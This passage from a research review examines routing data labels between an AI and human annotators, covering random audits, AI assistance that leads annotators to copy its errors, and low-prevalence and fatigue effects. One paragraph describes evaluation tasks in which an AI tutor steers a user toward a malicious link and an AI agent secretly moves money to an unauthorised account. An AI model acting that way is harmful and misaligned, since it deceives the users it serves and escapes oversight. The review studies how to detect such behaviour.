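Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker generalisation. They estimated the difficulty of questions from the results of thousands of language models, divided each of six datasets into ten levels, and trained models on one level at a time. The models improved mostly on neighbouring levels. When the training and test levels were far apart, training sometimes made a model worse.

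Part of the disagreement may come from how difficulty is defined. Hase and colleagues mainly used human measures, such as school grade, and Kordi and colleagues found that these were only weakly related to difficulty for models. A test set that is hard for people may therefore contain many questions that are easy for a model. For the same reason, a developer can't find the items people label well just by choosing those on which the AI is confident.

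The training method also matters. Kordi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on simpler planning tasks improved performance on harder ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, generalised best. Kordi and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Zhiqing Sun and colleagues, which found that reward models can generalise to harder data even when fine-tuned language models may not.

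A mixture of difficulties seems safer than easy items alone. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied models that learn from a teacher model's feedback on their own answers. Models trained only on very easy or very hard mathematics generally did worse than those trained on a varied set. The developer also needs some hard items with trusted labels to check whether the reward model has generalised. If every valid short proof happens to be neatly written, the model could learn to reward neatness, and testing it on more short proofs wouldn't reveal the problem.

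### Why people should also see a random sample

Every rule based on the AI's uncertainty misses its confident mistakes. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, routing left about 206 wrong labels, and about 125 of them were on sentences the AI had labeled itself. A developer without reference labels would need to check a random sample of the items the AI labels to estimate how common such errors are.

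The judge experiment by Xu and colleagues may show the same problem. On RewardBench's safety questions, sending random pairs to the judge gave 91.6% accuracy at the largest budget, while sending unfamiliar pairs gave 90.0%. Confident mistakes may explain the difference. But the two routers may have sent different numbers of safety pairs to the judge, and the random result was slightly better than using the judge for everything, so some of the difference is probably due to chance.

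If the AI errs on 8% of the items it keeps, a developer could estimate that rate from a random sample of 200 with reliable labels, with a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. Ordinary human labels are not reliable enough for this. If people err on 18% of these items and their errors are independent of the AI's, people and the AI will disagree on 23% of them. A developer who counted every disagreement as an AI error would estimate the AI's error rate at nearly three times its true value.

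Having experts label all 200 items would cost $2,000 at $10 each. Buying one ordinary label per item for $1 and sending an expert only the items on which the annotator and the AI disagree would cost about $660. This misses items on which the annotator and the AI make the same mistake, so the measured error rate would be 6.6%, or lower if their errors are correlated. Sending the expert a few items on which they agree would help show how far the measured rate is below the true rate.

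The random sample also provides estimates that the other rules need. Learning to defer requires an estimate of human accuracy on all kinds of items, and information gain requires a model of when people make mistakes. A router that sends only hard items can't provide either for the rest of the dataset. The developer also has no human labels above the router's threshold to show whether it is in the wrong place.

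The estimates need updating, since people tire and AI models change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) presents a method that adjusts deferral as an expert's reliability changes, though it has so far been tested only with simulated experts. According to the paper, a lower reliability estimate shifts cases from the expert to the model, leaving fewer human checks on the model's mistakes. Reserving a fixed share of labels for random items ensures that people still see some of those cases.

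Random checks use human labels that would otherwise go to the items where people help most. In the fact-checking study, people corrected a net 11 labels for every 100 sentences routed to them. Moving 50 of the 280 human labels to a random sample would leave about five more wrong labels in the dataset. The developer shouldn't automatically replace the AI's labels with the human labels from the random sample, because people were less accurate than the AI on the sentences it didn't route to them.

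A sample of 50 is enough to distinguish an AI error rate of 8% from one of 25%, but not from one of 5%. If the AI is confidently wrong on 1% of items, a sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 200 has a 13% chance.

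## How routing and AI assistance change the annotators

An annotator's accuracy on an item depends partly on what help they get, how much practice they have had, and perhaps what else is in the queue, though the calculations so far have treated it as fixed. Researchers have measured some of these effects, but mostly in fact-checking, exam-style questions and visual search. None of the experiments below tested preference labelling.

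### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of AI assistance on sentences that their AI fact-checker was unsure about. They split participants into ten groups of about 72 people, one of which had no help. The fact-checker had already searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and given a verdict, and the researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups.

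On the 280 routed sentences, accuracy improved significantly only when people saw the search results and selected quotations without the reasoning or verdict. They were then right 73.3% of the time. The paper gives the unassisted accuracy as 69.3% in a figure caption and 67.3% in its appendix. The lower figure fits the paper's other results, so the gain was probably six points rather than four. At 67.3%, five independent unassisted votes would reach about 80% accuracy, not the 82% estimated earlier from 69%.

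The table groups sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right. The last column is a calculation that assumes people make independent errors within each group.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | One rating, all routed sentences | Majority of five (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 80% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 86% |
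| The same plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% (calculated) | 69.8% | 75% |

The quotations helped people when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because a careful reader could still use the evidence even if the AI had misjudged it. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people even more when the AI was right, but made them much less accurate when it was wrong.

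Search results without the selected quotations made almost no difference. A "debate" format, which gave people one argument for each verdict, also made almost no difference, with accuracy at 64.9%. The researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides, and participants had to read twice as much text as in the next-longest format.

Paying people for accuracy didn't stop the AI's mistakes from misleading them. Jain and colleagues offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. On sentences the AI got wrong, unassisted people were right about 61% of the time without the bonus and 67% with it. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those sentences than unassisted people with the same bonus.

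In a further experiment, majority votes from people who saw the quotations raised the accuracy of the whole dataset to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing to unassisted people. Some of this gain may be due to practice, because the further experiment was open to people who had already taken part, while the 89.3% came from the first wave of participants. The help also slowed participants to about 15 ratings an hour, compared with 25 in the first unassisted experiment, though they were working on harder sentences.

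### Why copied errors do more damage

Showing annotators the AI's reasoning and verdict looks slightly better than giving no help when each sentence gets one rating, but worse when it gets five. On the sentences the AI got wrong, fewer than half of the ratings were right, so a majority vote would usually repeat the AI's mistake. The developer sends these sentences to people hoping to correct such mistakes, but an annotator who copies the AI's verdict only duplicates a label the developer already has.

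*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much AI suggestions can increase agreement among annotators. Its main experiment used 200 quotations from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people tagged each quotation with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism", either unaided or after seeing tags suggested by GPT-4.

Without suggestions, a majority of annotators applied 40% of GPT-4's tags. With suggestions, a majority applied between 81% and 87%, depending on how the researchers presented them. When the interface highlighted the suggested tags in advance, all five annotators applied 38% of them, up from 8%. Annotators became more confident but no faster.

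Labels like these also make the AI look better than it is. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the majority labels using F1, which combines the share of the AI's tags that people also applied with the share of people's tags that the AI found. The average score was 0.47 against unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The number of quotations labelled with the theme "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19. These themes are subjective, so the experiment shows only that the labels moved towards the AI's interpretation, not that the new labels were wrong.

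When annotators copy an AI's errors, the reward model can learn the AI's biases. Suppose an AI judge always favours the longer answer, and annotators copy its verdict on 30% of close pairs with a true margin of 0.5. The labels are then the same as in the earlier example where 30% of annotators chose by length, so the reward model scores the better answer lower whenever it is shorter. If the same number of errors were unrelated to length, the learned margin would shrink from 0.5 to 0.35, but the better answer would still score higher.

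Errors copied from the AI are also hard to detect from the labels alone. They raise agreement between annotators, and a model such as Dawid-Skene would count that agreement as evidence of accuracy. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. Recording that initial decision would also give the developer an independent label to compare with the final one.

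### Suggested answers and smaller questions

In the mixed-task study, Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of help on the 122 test items where their AI was least confident. The first showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%.

Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% when the AI was right and from 19.3% to 24.6% when it was wrong, though the second increase could be due to chance. Participants adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% when it was wrong. They also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

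The suggestions nearly eliminated the benefit of voting. With them, taking the majority answer raised accuracy only from 38.3% to 38.5%, compared with almost seven points without them. On FACTS Search, the source where routing had looked most useful, the majority was right on six of 20 items with suggestions and nine without, but a difference of three items is too small to establish a real decline.

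The second kind of help split each item into an average of about nine subtasks. The AI answered each subtask, asked people for help on the roughly one-fifth where its confidence was below 80%, and then combined the answers. The table shows how many items had a correct majority result.

| Task | Items | Without help | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| Questions about long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 |
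| *Humanity's Last Exam* | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Logic and other reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Deception tasks | 17 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 43 | 36 |

Subtasks worked well for questions made up of separate facts. For example, a person can look up who joined a council in a certain year without understanding the rest of the question. On long stories, the AI answered almost all of the subtasks, so we can learn little about human help from the gain there.

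The deception tasks failed because the assisting AI split the wrong problem into subtasks. In one conversation, an AI tutor was steering a user towards a malicious link while discussing gardening. The assisting AI produced ten subtasks on topics such as weeds and ground cover, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another case, an AI agent was secretly moving money to an unauthorised account. The assisting AI produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheets and payments and answered all of them confidently, so people had nothing to correct.

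A developer could make a similar mistake with the two proofs by using subtasks about notation and layout, which wouldn't help an annotator find the division by zero. Showing the annotator the relevant line, without saying which proof is better, would be closer to the quotations that worked in fact-checking. None of these studies tested this on preference pairs, and the choice of line could reveal the AI's opinion.

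### What practice changes

Jain and colleagues later repeated their unassisted experiment with people from the same pool, many of whom had more experience. Across all 1,918 sentences, individual accuracy was 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first experiment.

This improvement helped about as much as collecting several votes from less practised people. The whole dataset was 89.7% accurate with one practised person's rating for each routed sentence, compared with 89.3% in the first wave, which used majority votes and an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. A developer who keeps the same annotators may therefore need fewer votes per item.

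The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of practice. Participants had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks, and the people who returned may have been better than those who left. On the routed sentences, unassisted accuracy rose from 67.3% in the second wave to 74.1% in the third. Some of that increase could have come from a change in what participants were shown, since the second-wave group saw only the 611 sentences with the lowest AI confidence, while the third-wave group worked through the full set.

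The quotations no longer significantly helped these more experienced participants. Showing them everything, including the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the routed sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The AI was right on only 60.5% of those sentences, so now that participants could judge them better on their own, following the AI would lower their accuracy more.

A developer who tests assistance only once, on new annotators, could therefore keep using it after it has become harmful. The developer could check for this by withholding assistance on a random share of routed items and comparing annotators' accuracy with and without it on items that have trusted labels. Comparing agreement wouldn't work, because annotators who copy the same AI verdict agree more whether or not the verdict is right.

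### Telling people that the AI was unsure

Even without showing its answer, a developer can tell annotators that the AI has passed an item to them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with 198 people and 80 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. The AI had been unsure whether each photograph contained an animal. Every participant judged 20 photographs under each of four conditions:

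| Message with the photograph | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from the averages in the paper. Telling people that the AI had deferred improved their accuracy by 3.5 points, while showing them its prediction reduced their accuracy. The researchers had chosen photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% under the other conditions.

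Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder when they knew the AI had deferred, but they did not measure how long people spent on each photograph. The benefit also might not last in a queue where every item comes from the router, because the deferral message would appear every time. Participants saw it on only half of the photographs, so they could use it to decide where to make an extra effort. The researchers doubt that these particular effects will hold for other datasets or for experts.

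In an experiment with 196 people, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found that performance and satisfaction improved when an AI delegated part of the work, whether or not people knew about it. Participants also felt more capable. However, this result may not apply to a router that sends people only the items hardest for the AI, because systems that learn when to delegate can choose items that suit people.

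### When the queue changes what people expect

Routing can also change how often each label is the right answer. Suppose only 10% of a chatbot's sentences are inaccurate, and a router sends people just the uncertain ones, which the AI gives a 38% to 62% chance of being inaccurate. If these probabilities are calibrated, between 38% and 62% of the sentences people review will be inaccurate.

People adjust to how often they find what they are looking for. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a well-known visual search experiment in which reducing the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the share of missed targets from 7% to 30%.

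*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but they were no worse at telling targets from other objects. The shift in threshold was large (1.8 standard deviations), but this is probably an overestimate because smaller studies found larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible results had usable data.

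In a simple model, the evidence against inaccurate sentences averages two standard deviations more than the evidence against accurate ones. A threshold halfway between the two averages misses 16% of inaccurate sentences and wrongly rejects 16% of accurate ones. Raising the threshold by half a standard deviation increases misses to 31% and reduces wrong rejections to 7%.

| Share of inaccurate sentences | Error rate at the halfway threshold | Error rate at the higher threshold |
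|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the routed queue | 16% | 19% |
| 10%, as in a random sample | 16% | 9% |

In this example, an annotator who keeps the high threshold for rejection they used on ordinary sentences misses too many inaccurate ones in the routed queue. An annotator who has adapted to the queue wrongly rejects too many sentences when the developer mixes in a random sample. In both cases the annotator's error rate depends on the mix of sentences, even though their ability has not changed.

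The direction of the change is harder to predict for annotators. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each judgement whether they were right, but annotators of hard items seldom get that feedback. In some categorisation experiments without feedback, people instead broadened their idea of a category as examples became rarer.

Preference labelling avoids the simplest version of this problem if the developer randomises the order of the answers, because the first answer is then better about half the time in any queue. The mix of items in the queue could still affect how readily annotators declare a tie, choose "cannot tell" or mark an answer as harmful.

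Adding items with known labels may help annotators catch rare errors, though the evidence is mixed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, added known targets with feedback to a search for the letter T among Ls, and people missed fewer rare targets. With two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each appeared among the known items. If this carries over to annotation, known examples of arithmetic mistakes might help annotators find arithmetic mistakes but not invented quotations.

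Two older studies are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies. Only a burst of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with known cases inserted did not detect more cancers than having two people screen the images.

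### Fatigue and time pressure

A queue of only hard items might tire annotators or lead them to guess, but the experiments described here weren't designed to measure either effect. Jain and colleagues analysed only each participant's first 28 or 42 ratings, to limit the influence of fast workers, so their averages would miss any later decline. Xu and colleagues allowed an hour for up to 17 questions and showed a red border once someone had spent ten minutes on a question. They did not vary these limits, so their results can't show how much time pressure mattered.

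Caruso and colleagues compared visual searches with different time limits and found no significant effect on how far people's thresholds shifted. The limits were only a few seconds, so the result provides little guidance about someone who is paid by the item and has a proof that takes an hour to read.

A direct test would give two groups the same hard items, mixing in easy ones for only one group, and compare their accuracy at the start and end of a session. How much decline is acceptable depends on how much more accurate people are than the AI. The AI's labels would become the better choice if fatigue lowered people's accuracy by more than about 11 points in the original fact-checking experiment, or about five in the MIT study.
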